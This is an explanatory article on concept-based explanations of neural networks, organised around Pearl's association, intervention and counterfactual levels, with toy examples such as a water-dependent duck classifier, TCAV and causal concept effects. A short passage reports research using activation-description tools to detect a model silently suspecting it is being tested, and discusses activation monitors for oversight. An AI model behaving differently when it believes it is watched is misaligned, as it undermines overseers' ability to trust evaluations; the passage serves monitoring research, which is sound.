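# Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Models at Three Causal Levels: Association, Intervention and Counterfactual

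## What are the three levels of causal question, and how do they apply to concepts?

A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes an output, such as a label or a probability. It does this through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. Researchers call the numbers at an internal layer the network's activations for that input. Anyone who has a copy of the network can print every activation and repeat every step, but a loan applicant could not learn from that long list of numbers why the network rejected her application.

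Concept-based explanations describe a neural network's behaviour in ordinary terms. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as "striped" or "has a degree". The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of explanation. Some attach a concept to a particular unit inside the network, and some highlight the part of an image that best represents the concept. Others relate a concept to an output. For example, when a bird classifier labels a picture "parrot", the explanation might be that the bird has a certain beak.

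The sentence "It answered 'parrot' because of the beak" makes a causal claim that can be read in three ways. It could mean that the beak and the label go together across many pictures, that painting such beaks into pictures would make the label more common, or that this particular picture would have received another label if its beak had been different. Evidence for one reading is often poor evidence for another. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose "has red plumage" concept is active on every picture of a cardinal, but whose prediction depends on the crest. An explanation that cites the plumage looks right because cardinals are red, but it is not faithful because it does not match what drives the output. Rountree and colleagues think that most concept explanations are still correlational in this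 way.

### Pearl's hierarchy

Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, also known as the "ladder of causation". *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* traces the scheme to the first chapter of his book *Causality* (2000, revised 2009). Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives an example of each level. At the associational level, a shop's records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. At the interventional level, the question is what will happen if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. Old sales figures do not settle this, because customers may react differently to the new price than they did when prices were high for other reasons. At the counterfactual level, the question is about a case that has already happened, such as what Joe, who has a certain salary and two years of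 college, would earn if he had finished.

A model that answers counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, and a model that answers interventional questions can also answer questions about plain observation, which is the case where nobody intervenes. The reverse is not true. As Pearl points out, a researcher who has given patients a drug cannot repeat the experiment on the same patients without it.

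Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to the inside of a language model, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a pattern of activations in a layer predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has an interventional result for the conditions tested. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it did not refuse. The answer does not extend to other prompts without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues complain that papers in the field regularly describe associational evidence in interventional or counterfactual language.

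### Structural causal models and a duck classifier

Stating the differences between the three levels exactly requires a description of how the data are generated. A structural causal model gives this description as a set of equations, each expressing a variable as a function of its direct causes and a background variable. Background variables stand for whatever the model leaves out, and all the randomness comes from them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels in terms of a structural causal model.

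Take an invented classifier that answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a photo contains a duck. Half of all photos come from a lake. A duck appears in 90% of the lake photos and in 10% of the others, and water is visible in every lake photo and in no other. One structural causal model that fits these facts is:

- Lake = U₁, a fair coin.
- Duck = Lake, unless U₂ = 1. That happens in 10% of photos and reverses the value.
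- Water = Lake.
- Photo = a function of Duck, Water and U₃, where U₃ covers the light, the angle and everything else in the frame.
- Output = "yes" if the photo shows water, otherwise "no".

The classifier depends only on water. Suppose its developers do not know this and test it on 1,000 photos. About 500 contain a duck, and 450 of those come from the lake, so the classifier outputs "yes" for 90% of duck photos. Of the 500 photos without a duck, 50 come from the lake, so it outputs "yes" for 10% of those. At the associational level, the classifier detects ducks fairly well.

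An intervention, written do(C = c), sets C to c from outside and cuts C off from its usual causes. In the model, this replaces the equation for C with the constant c. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the pressure gauge on an espresso machine to show how this differs from observing. A reading of zero normally indicates no pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure. For the classifier, do(Duck = 1) puts a duck in every photo. The equation for Water stays the same, so half the photos still show water and the output is "yes" for 50% of all photos. The figure is also 50% under do(Duck = 0), so the average difference between the two settings, which later work on concepts calls the causal concept effect, is zero. In the observed data, the difference was 80 percentage points.

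The lake explains the gap because it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either affecting the other. Water is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another, because moving the photographer to the lake changes the output only by bringing water into the frame. Real classifiers have similar problems. Kaddour and colleagues describe work by Singla and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos where birds tend to appear with trees and boughs. Classifiers trained on it were more likely to mislabel the same object against a different background.

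The counterfactual level concerns a single photo. For example, if a photo shows a duck on a lake and the output was "yes", would the output have been "yes" without the duck? Answering this with a structural causal model takes three steps, which Kaddour and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background variables from what happened. The photo comes from the lake, so U₁ = 1. The duck is there as expected, so U₂ = 0. The particular light and angle fix U₃.
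2. Make the change, replacing the equation for Duck with Duck = 0.
3. Recompute everything else with the same background variables. Lake and Water are still 1, the photo is the same scene with no duck in it, and the output is still "yes".

The first step distinguishes this from an intervention by setting the background variables to the values they had in this photo. Under do(Duck = 0) alone, they keep their usual spread, and the answer is an average over all sorts of photos. Changing Lake instead of Duck also removes the duck, because in this model the lake was the reason for it. If the same photographer had stood away from the lake, Lake would be 0 and, because U₂ is still 0, there would be no duck. There would be no water either, so the output would become "no".

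Explanation research also uses "counterfactual" more loosely. Many methods search for an input that resembles the original but gets a different output, and present the pair as a "counterfactual explanation", even if no causal model is involved. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a contrastive explanation and reserves "counterfactual" for answers produced by the three steps, which seems the only way to avoid confusion.

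In the duck example, the association suggests an effect where there is none, but an association can also suggest the opposite of the true effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population where some people have a natural resistance to a disease, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the rest. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% if no one were, because it harms people without resistance. The counterfactual level adds information that neither comparison contains. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. So the doctors were choosing their patients well, even though the drug is harmful on average.

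### The world and the network

The duck model conflates two causal systems. In the world, places lead to ducks and water, which lead to photos. In the network, a photo leads to activations, which lead to an output. "The duck concept affects the output" can be a claim about either system, and it may be true of one and false of the other.

Suppose an engineer studying the classifier finds an activation that responds to water. Because water is present in 90% of duck photos, the activation is high on most photos with ducks and low on most photos without, and she labels it "duck". She then sets it to a high value on photos where it was low, and the output switches to "yes". This is a valid interventional result about the network, but adding a duck to a photo or removing one will not change the output. The reverse mismatch can occur just as easily. Where the photographer stands has a large effect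 on the output, although the network may contain nothing that represents location apart from the water in the frame.

| Level | Question about ducks in the world | Question about an activation in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do photos with ducks get "yes" more often? | Is the activation higher when the output is "yes"? |
| Interventional | How often would the output be "yes" if every photo had a duck? | How often would it be "yes" if the activation were high for every photo? |
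| Counterfactual | Would this photo have got "yes" without its duck? | Would this photo have got "yes" with a lower activation? |

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) made a similar distinction for methods that divide the credit for an output among the input features. They separate the true features of an object from the values fed into the algorithm, and they are interested only in the effect of the values. In their simplest example, a function returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data. A method that conditions on observed values gives the ignored input half of the credit, while one that sets inputs by intervention gives it none. Computing the interventional answer requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, not how the features relate to one another in the world.

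Causal questions are harder to pose about concepts, because a concept is usually not an input. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and "remove the duck" doesn't specify how to change them unless we also say what the photo would look like without the duck. Bjøru and colleagues therefore build their framework from three parts: a causal model of the concepts, a mapping from concepts and other unnamed factors to an input, and the network itself. In this framework, concepts are indirect causes of the prediction. The causal model matters because concepts affect one another. In their model of face photographs, making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so part of the effect of age on a classifier's output may be due to the change in hair. They also distinguish the network's prediction from the attribute it predicts, since a photo causes the prediction "young" but doesn't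 cause the person to be young.

Rountree and colleagues, by contrast, train a network to pass its computation through a set of concept representations, which their analysis treats as mediators between the input and the output. They specify that every effect they measure is an effect of those representations inside their own architecture, not a claim about what would happen if the input were different.

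### Why experiments can leave individual cases open

Experiments cannot settle every question about individual cases, however many are run. Two more invented models show why. Let N be the result of a fair coin flip, made afresh for each photo, independent of whether there is a duck, and hidden from the investigators. It might be some detail of the image file that nobody recorded. Model A outputs "yes" whenever N = 1 and ignores ducks. Model B outputs "duck XOR N", which means "yes" when either there is a duck or N = 1, but not both.

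| Duck in photo | N | A's output | A's output with Duck reversed | B's output | B's output with Duck reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | 0 | no | no | yes | no |
| no | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| no | 0 | no | no | no | yes |

Models A and B both output "yes" for half the photos with ducks and half the photos without. If an experimenter puts ducks into a random half of the photos and keeps them out of the rest, both models again output "yes" for 50% of each group. The experimenter can't distinguish A from B with any amount of such data, even though the duck never changes A's output and changes B's output for every photo. The effects in B cancel exactly because the duck changes as many answers from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no".

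Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical version, originally from Pearl. A patient took a treatment and died, and trials show that the treatment has no effect on the survival rate. All the data are consistent with a model in which the patient would have died anyway, and also with one in which the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the causal hierarchy theorem that cases like these coins are typical. For almost every structural causal model, complete data at one level do not settle all the questions at the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, since for any model there is another with the same observational data and different effects. Between intervention and counterfactual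 there are a few. For example, if Y copies X and no background variable could make a difference, experiments reveal the whole mechanism and so settle every counterfactual question.

The original duck model is not one of the exceptions. In that model, a duck appears at the lake and not elsewhere, with a 10% chance of reversal, so a duck photographed at the lake would never have been in the picture elsewhere. A different equation fits the same percentages: one photo in ten would have a duck wherever it was taken, one in ten would have none anywhere, and the other eight would have a duck only at the lake. Under that equation, a lake photo with a duck would have had a one-in-nine chance of showing a duck if taken elsewhere. Sending photographers to random places would not show which equation is right.

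Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem is not a general impossibility result. Causal inference is still possible, but the missing information has to come from assumptions. Suppose the duck classifier's developers know that the lake is the only common cause of ducks and of the output. They can then compare photos with and without ducks separately at the lake and elsewhere. The output is always "yes" at the lake and always "no" elsewhere, so the duck makes no difference in either place. Averaging over the two places gives the correct effect of zero without any intervention. This relies on the developers' knowledge that the lake is the only common cause, which they could not have learned from the photos.

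Counterfactual questions are harder to answer. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a second version of the theorem and conclude that statistical data cannot verify any assumption strong enough to let experiments determine counterfactual probabilities in general. Particular counterfactual questions may still be answerable. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim study counterfactual quantities that experimenters can measure with special forms of randomisation. A counterfactual is identifiable if the available data and assumptions fix a unique answer, and this has to be checked for each question.

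Unlike a patient, a neural network can be run twice. Its equations are in the code, so for the right-hand column of the earlier table, a researcher can feed in the same photo, change one activation and read off the new output. Running models A and B on a photo and then on the same photo without the duck would also distinguish them immediately, but the second photo must have the same N. An editing tool may redraw N when it removes the duck, and half of A's answers will then change for reasons unrelated to ducks. Access to the network does not solve this problem, because what the photo would have been without the duck is a fact about the world.

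## What can an explanation based on association tell us?

Most methods for finding which of a network's activations correspond to a concept begin at the associational level. They compare the network's activations on inputs with and without the concept.

### Probing

Probing is the simplest of these methods. A researcher collects inputs, labels each one by whether it has the concept, and records the network's activations at one layer. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on new inputs. The network itself does not change. Most probes are linear, which means that they compute a weighted sum of the activations and predict that the concept is present if the sum passes a threshold. Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful classifier might learn to compute the concept on its own, and its success would then be weak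 evidence about the network.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used the accuracy of such classifiers to estimate where concepts first become readable in an image network. Classifiers for simple concepts such as colours were accurate at every layer, while those for objects and other abstract concepts became more accurate in the later layers.

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. The activations may also represent only a proxy for the concept, such as water for ducks, because the two often appear together. Confounders also occur inside networks. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a layer's activations predict refusal, an earlier layer may be encoding some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

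A probe's failure is also weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a concept. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) imagine a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layers have to arrange the animals so that a flat boundary separates each pair of species. But if tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no straight line separates the striped animals from the rest. A linear probe for stripes would then fail, even though the network keeps the striped species well apart from the others. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region that can have several separate parts, and they score a class by the share of its examples that fall inside the region. This removes the assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction, but the score still measures overlap.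 For photos that get "yes" from the duck classifier, the score for "duck" would be 0.9.

### Concept vectors and TCAV

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept matters to a network's output, and not only whether it is readable. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), was one of the first to explain a network in terms of concepts that the user chooses after training. To ask whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", an analyst does the following:

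1. Gather pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the activations of both at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weights form the concept vector v, which points from the random pictures towards the striped ones.
3. For each zebra picture x, with activations a(x), compute how fast the network's zebra score h rises as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
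4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

The score counts only the sign of the derivative, not its size. Even a set of pictures with nothing in common yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. The test removed a spurious finding that dots matter for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier. The results that passed included links between "red" and fire engines and between "female" and aprons.

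They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on these pictures, each with a different rate of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If a network stayed accurate, it had been relying on the object, and if not, on the caption. All four networks relied mainly on the object for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on the object or the caption varied with the rate of wrong captions. The TCAV scores closely matched both results.

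### How TCAV goes wrong on ducks

Suppose the duck classifier has a layer with two activations, one that is 1 when the photo shows a duck and one that is 1 when it shows water. The output score equals the water activation, so ducks have no effect on it.

One common way to make a concept vector is to subtract the average activations of photos without the concept from the average for photos with it. Photos with ducks average (1, 0.9), because 90% of them show water. Photos without ducks average (0, 0.1). The difference is (1, 0.8). The score rises by one unit per unit of water activation and does not change with duck activation, so its gradient is (0, 1), and the derivative along the vector is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. This is positive for every photo, so TCAV is 1, the highest possible value. The significance test does not help, because it is designed to filter out vectors that result from accidents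 of sampling. The link between ducks and water is a real feature of the data, so fresh samples of photos would give nearly the same vector each time.

A classifier trained to detect ducks could avoid the mistake if it were fitted by ordinary least squares. The duck activation alone predicts the label perfectly, so the fit gives water no weight and the vector is (1, 0). But developers usually penalize large weights to prevent overfitting. Because the duck and water activations are correlated, using both allows smaller weights, so the penalty moves some of the weight to water. In ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error, the vector here is proportional to (0.0225 + 0.25λ, 0.2λ). The water weight is positive for any λ above zero, which is enough to produce the maximum score because TCAV counts only signs. As λ grows, the direction approaches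 (1, 0.8) again.

| Method | Vector (duck, water), scaled | Derivative | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Least squares, no penalty | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.01 | (1, 0.08) | 0.08 | 1 |
| Difference of averages, balanced photos | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses photos chosen so that ducks appear on water exactly as often as they appear elsewhere. Kim and colleagues did something similar in the caption experiment. They shuffled all the pixels outside the caption in the pictures used to learn the caption vector, so the vector could not encode the look of a cab. Vectors learned from ordinary photographs did encode things that appear alongside the concept. For example, when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that chief executives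 wear.

If the network had no duck activation, neither balanced photos nor a better fit would help, because any vector for "duck" would have to be built from features that tend to appear with ducks.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless recommends the difference of averages over the weights of a classifier. In its simplest simulation, the concept moves the activations along one axis while unrelated noise runs diagonally across it. The classifier's vector tilts away from the noise because this better separates examples with and without the concept, so it no longer points along the concept's axis. Averaging cancels the noise and recovers the axis. The paper reports the same pattern in trained networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions, and compared each vector with the change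 in activations between versions of the same image with and without the concept. In VGG16, a standard image network, the difference of averages was closer to the true change at all 13 convolutional layers on three datasets, although the classifier's weights separated the groups better.

Averaging removes the noise in the simulation because that noise is independent of the concept, but it preserves the water in the duck example because water and ducks tend to appear together. Which vector is better therefore depends on how the concept relates to everything else in the example photos, and an analyst cannot determine that from the vector.

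TCAV thus combines two levels. The derivative measures how the network responds to a very small change in the activations. The vector, which connects that change to a word, comes from association. Moving the activations along (1, 0.8) does raise the score, but it would be false to conclude that ducks raise it. A later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), describes the method as testing only whether a concept is related to a prediction.

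They add that several weakly related concepts may turn up while the important one goes unnoticed, and they describe a "completeness score" for detecting this. It measures how much of the network's accuracy remains when predictions are based only on how strongly each known concept is present. Yet this measure is also associational, as one of their examples shows. In it, a model outputs "yes" when an odd number of independent coin flips are heads. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output, so the completeness score of the known flips is zero, even though turning over any one of those coins would reverse the output.

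### Labels and translations for language models

TCAV needs a person to propose the concept. Two newer kinds of tool search a language model for concepts that nobody has specified in advance.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Since a dictionary may have many thousands of features, a language model usually labels them by reading passages where each feature is most active and describing what the passages share. Researchers usually check a label by testing whether it predicts when the feature will be active in new text. Joshi and colleagues classify these labels as associational because a label can pass this check even if the feature doesn't affect anything the model does.

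Another weakness of the check is that such label scores can be high even on random structure, a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that Joshi and colleagues cite. An arbitrary combination of activations will be higher on some passages than on others, and if those passages share a word or topic, a label can describe them accurately. A high score therefore does not establish that the model learned a concept matching the label.

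The second kind of tool translates activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies are first trained on text summaries. Later training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

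The duck example shows why good reconstruction does not guarantee the right word. Suppose the activation represents water, and the description contains only "duck" or "no duck". The reconstructor's best guesses are then 0.9 and 0.1, which recover 64% of the variance. The word "water" would recover all of it, so training favours the better description, but a description can still score well by naming something that often occurs with the true concept. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those in this example.

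Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions often include false statements about the text the model was reading. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false statements did not fall during training. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words.

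Statements about what the model is thinking are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. Researchers have used the descriptions to detect when Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, suspects that it is being tested but does not say so. As the researchers expected, the descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often after a test was made more realistic. The descriptions flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions from ordinary use, but both were conversations about designing tests, so a description that mentions testing may reflect the topic of the conversation instead of a suspicion of being tested. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside examination of the method, allows for the opposite error, rejecting a correct description. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, it is probably wrong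 about the computation, but nobody can rule out that it is right.

Besides reading the descriptions, the researchers intervened on the model in one check. They edited a description, converted it back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, this changed the planned rhyme of a poem.

The Jacobian lens, a newer method that also uses derivatives, reads concepts from a language model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how strongly each of a network's later numbers responds to each earlier one. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, so unlike TCAV, it does not need labelled examples of a concept. The average can mislead because some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and largely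 discards the groups that give poor readings. They present the work as preliminary.

### When is association enough?

An association is sufficient for detection and prediction as long as it holds in the cases that matter. For example, someone who wants to know whether a photo contains a duck does not need to know whether the network uses the concept of a duck.

This is part of the appeal of pragmatic interpretability, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that bear directly on AI safety and measures progress by results on "proxy tasks", which are testable stand-ins for those problems. The paper recommends starting with the simplest methods, including probing, and designing new ones only after those have failed.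 On this view, a probe that detects the behaviour of interest is good enough, whatever its level in the causal hierarchy.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift and now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers monitor models largely by reading their outputs, including their written reasoning, and this may stop working as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey concludes that monitors that inspect activations directly are now more urgent.

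Associational evidence can also suggest where to look for the cause of a problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions produced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker, which led the team to suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The descriptions were useful even if they were not faithful in every detail, because the team could check the hypothesis against the data.

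Critics object to judging these tools by a chosen proxy task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, grants that the approach is attractive when time is short but considers it a mistake. Joshi and colleagues object more specifically that success on a proxy does not show when that success will carry over to new data. They want practitioners to state which quantity a tool estimates and under what conditions the result should transfer, not to give up proxies. They also report that methods that work on benchmarks often fail when the data shift.

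In the duck example, a monitor that detects ducks through the water activation is right 90% of the time on the original photos. If its owners start using it on a farm, where half the photos show ducks and none show water, it will never report a duck, so it will be right only 50% of the time, even though the network hasn't changed. A monitor that used a true duck activation would work as well as before.

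It is unclear how large this risk is for the monitors now in development. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are not well understood. The owners of the duck monitor could have found the problem by testing it on ducks away from water and on water without ducks, but they would first have had to suspect that water was the concept to vary.

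## How is the effect of a concept on a model's output defined and measured?

Once someone has named a concept to vary, the obvious test is to change it in the input, leave the network alone and compare the outputs. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this comparison into a definition. For a network f, an input X and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

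CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over the inputs that the world would produce under each setting. This is an interventional quantity. Replacing do(C = 1) and do(C = 0) with the plain observations C = 1 and C = 0 gives its associational counterpart, which compares the network's average output on inputs that happen to have the concept with its average on the rest. For the duck classifier, the associational difference is 0.8 and the CaCE is zero.

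Goyal and colleagues worried about the same kind of confounding as in the duck example. If bicycles and cars usually appear together in photos, many explanation methods would identify "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle", even if erasing the cars would barely change the output.

### The effect in a single case

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define a single-case version, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). Let u be the background state of affairs behind an actual input x, and let c′ be the new value of the concept. Then

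ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

The inputs are restaurant reviews, and the background variables u describe one diner's evening. Suppose a model predicts four stars for a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter, and two stars for the review the same diner would have written if the lobster had been terrible. The ICaCE of changing the food from good to terrible is then −2 stars. The formula contains an average because the diner could have described the same evening in different words. In the duck model, the background variables fix the whole photo, so no average is needed. ICaCE belongs to the counterfactual level because it holds fixed the background variables of a case that has already happened. Researchers mostly use it in benchmarks for explanation methods.

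The CaCE is the average, over all cases, of the individual effects of changing the concept from "absent" to "present". Effects in opposite directions can therefore cancel. In model B from the first section, which has a hidden coin flip, the duck changes the output for every photo, but the CaCE is zero.

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) object that average effects capture only changes in the mean, and they prefer information flow, a measure that depends on the output's whole distribution. Applied to a network's score, information flow would detect a concept that spreads the scores out without changing their average. It would not help with model B, because that model outputs "yes" for half the photos under either setting.

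### Tests where the true effect is known

To test how well CaCE can be estimated, Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could change a concept exactly. In the simplest one, every picture contains a single bar, the classifier tells horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is the bar's colour. Recolouring the bar gives two pictures that differ only in colour. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, a network with enough training data still ignored colour. The CaCE was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1. When the shares were 98% and 2%, the network did use colour, and the CaCE was 0.47.

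Another dataset was made by pasting the same cut-out object into photos of bathrooms and showers, two classes chosen because networks easily confuse them. When the classes were easier to separate, the classifiers tended to ignore the object, so there was no effect to measure.

Nobody can edit most photographs this precisely, so Goyal and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. In their version, both networks also receive the class label and the concept label, so a user can ask for the same code with a different concept. They used it in two ways:

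- **Decoder only.** Draw a random code, generate one image with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's outputs.
- **Encoder and decoder.** Encode a real image, generate its counterpart with the concept reversed, and compare the output for that counterpart with the output for the original.

The encoder-decoder method approximates the three steps of a counterfactual, using the encoder to infer the background variables. It can be applied to a chosen image. The table gives some of the results. The percentages are the share of images in each of the two classes that have the concept.

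| Dataset | True CaCE | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Observed difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
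| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The observed difference of 0.21 in the first row is almost exactly what the data alone would produce. If the classes are equally large, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that judges orientation correctly and ignores colour will answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars.

The scores in the TCAV column are shares of images, not changes in output, and their neutral value is 0.5. A score of 0.76 beside a CaCE of 0.00 is therefore a smaller error than it looks. TCAV still gives little idea of an effect's size, since the scores lie between 0.94 and 1 for true effects from 0.33 to 0.69.

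The decoder-only estimates are close to the true effects throughout, but the encoder-decoder estimates are often half the true effect or less, possibly because the encoder-decoder method compares a real image with a generated one, so any flaw in the generated image affects the measured difference. The decoder-only method compares two generated images, which are likely to share the same flaws. On a third dataset, of coloured handwritten digits, the estimates from both methods are within 0.005 of the true effects, which range from 0.058 to 0.094. The observed differences are about 0.06 too high.

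### Should education change along with gender?

"Change the concept" is ambiguous when one concept affects another. Take an invented network that scores job applications, and assume that in the world that produces them, gender affects education: 40% of the men and 80% of the women have a degree. The network gives these scores:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Degree | 0.8 | 0.7 |

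With education held fixed, the direct effect of changing an applicant from a man to a woman is −0.1, whether or not the applicant has a degree. The total effect also includes the change in education that the causal model implies. Men average 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 and women average 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the total effect is +0.1. Education is the mediator, and the path through it contributes (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.5 = +0.2, which outweighs the direct effect. In general, if a concept changes a mediator by α, and the output changes by β per unit of the concept and by γ per unit of the mediator, the total effect is β + αγ. According to *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026), this linear model is the most widely used in mediation research.

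The direct effect is the difference in the network's score between two applications that differ only in gender. This is the effect to measure when checking for discrimination, and here the network scores every woman lower than an otherwise identical man. The total effect is how scores would change if applicants' gender were different, along with everything that follows from it, so it depends on the world as well as the network. An employer who published only the total effect could claim that the network favours women.

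Both effects also exist for a single applicant. Suppose a man without a degree scores 0.3 and would have scored 0.2 as a woman with the same education. To find the total effect, we also need to know whether he would have had a degree as a woman. From the percentages, we can tell only that the probability is between two-thirds and 1, so his expected score as a woman could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.7.

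Direct effects are simple in this example because the penalty is the same at both levels of education. Suppose instead that the network marked down only women with degrees. The average direct effect would be −0.04 if education stayed as it is among men, and −0.08 if it stayed as it is among women. *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data* (2025) follows the usual convention of holding mediators at the values they would have had before the change, which gives −0.04 for a change from man to woman.

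Work on concept effects has not settled on whether to measure direct or total effects. Goyal and colleagues define CaCE by setting one concept and leaving all others unchanged, which makes it a direct effect, although they don't call it that. They note that such a change may be impossible, for example when two concepts exclude each other. Abraham and colleagues also measure direct effects, because the people who edited their reviews had to change one aspect of the meal and keep everything else constant. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests whether language models explain their own answers faithfully, gives a reason for measuring direct effects: an explanation should mention the concepts that influenced the answer directly, not those that mattered only by influencing other concepts.

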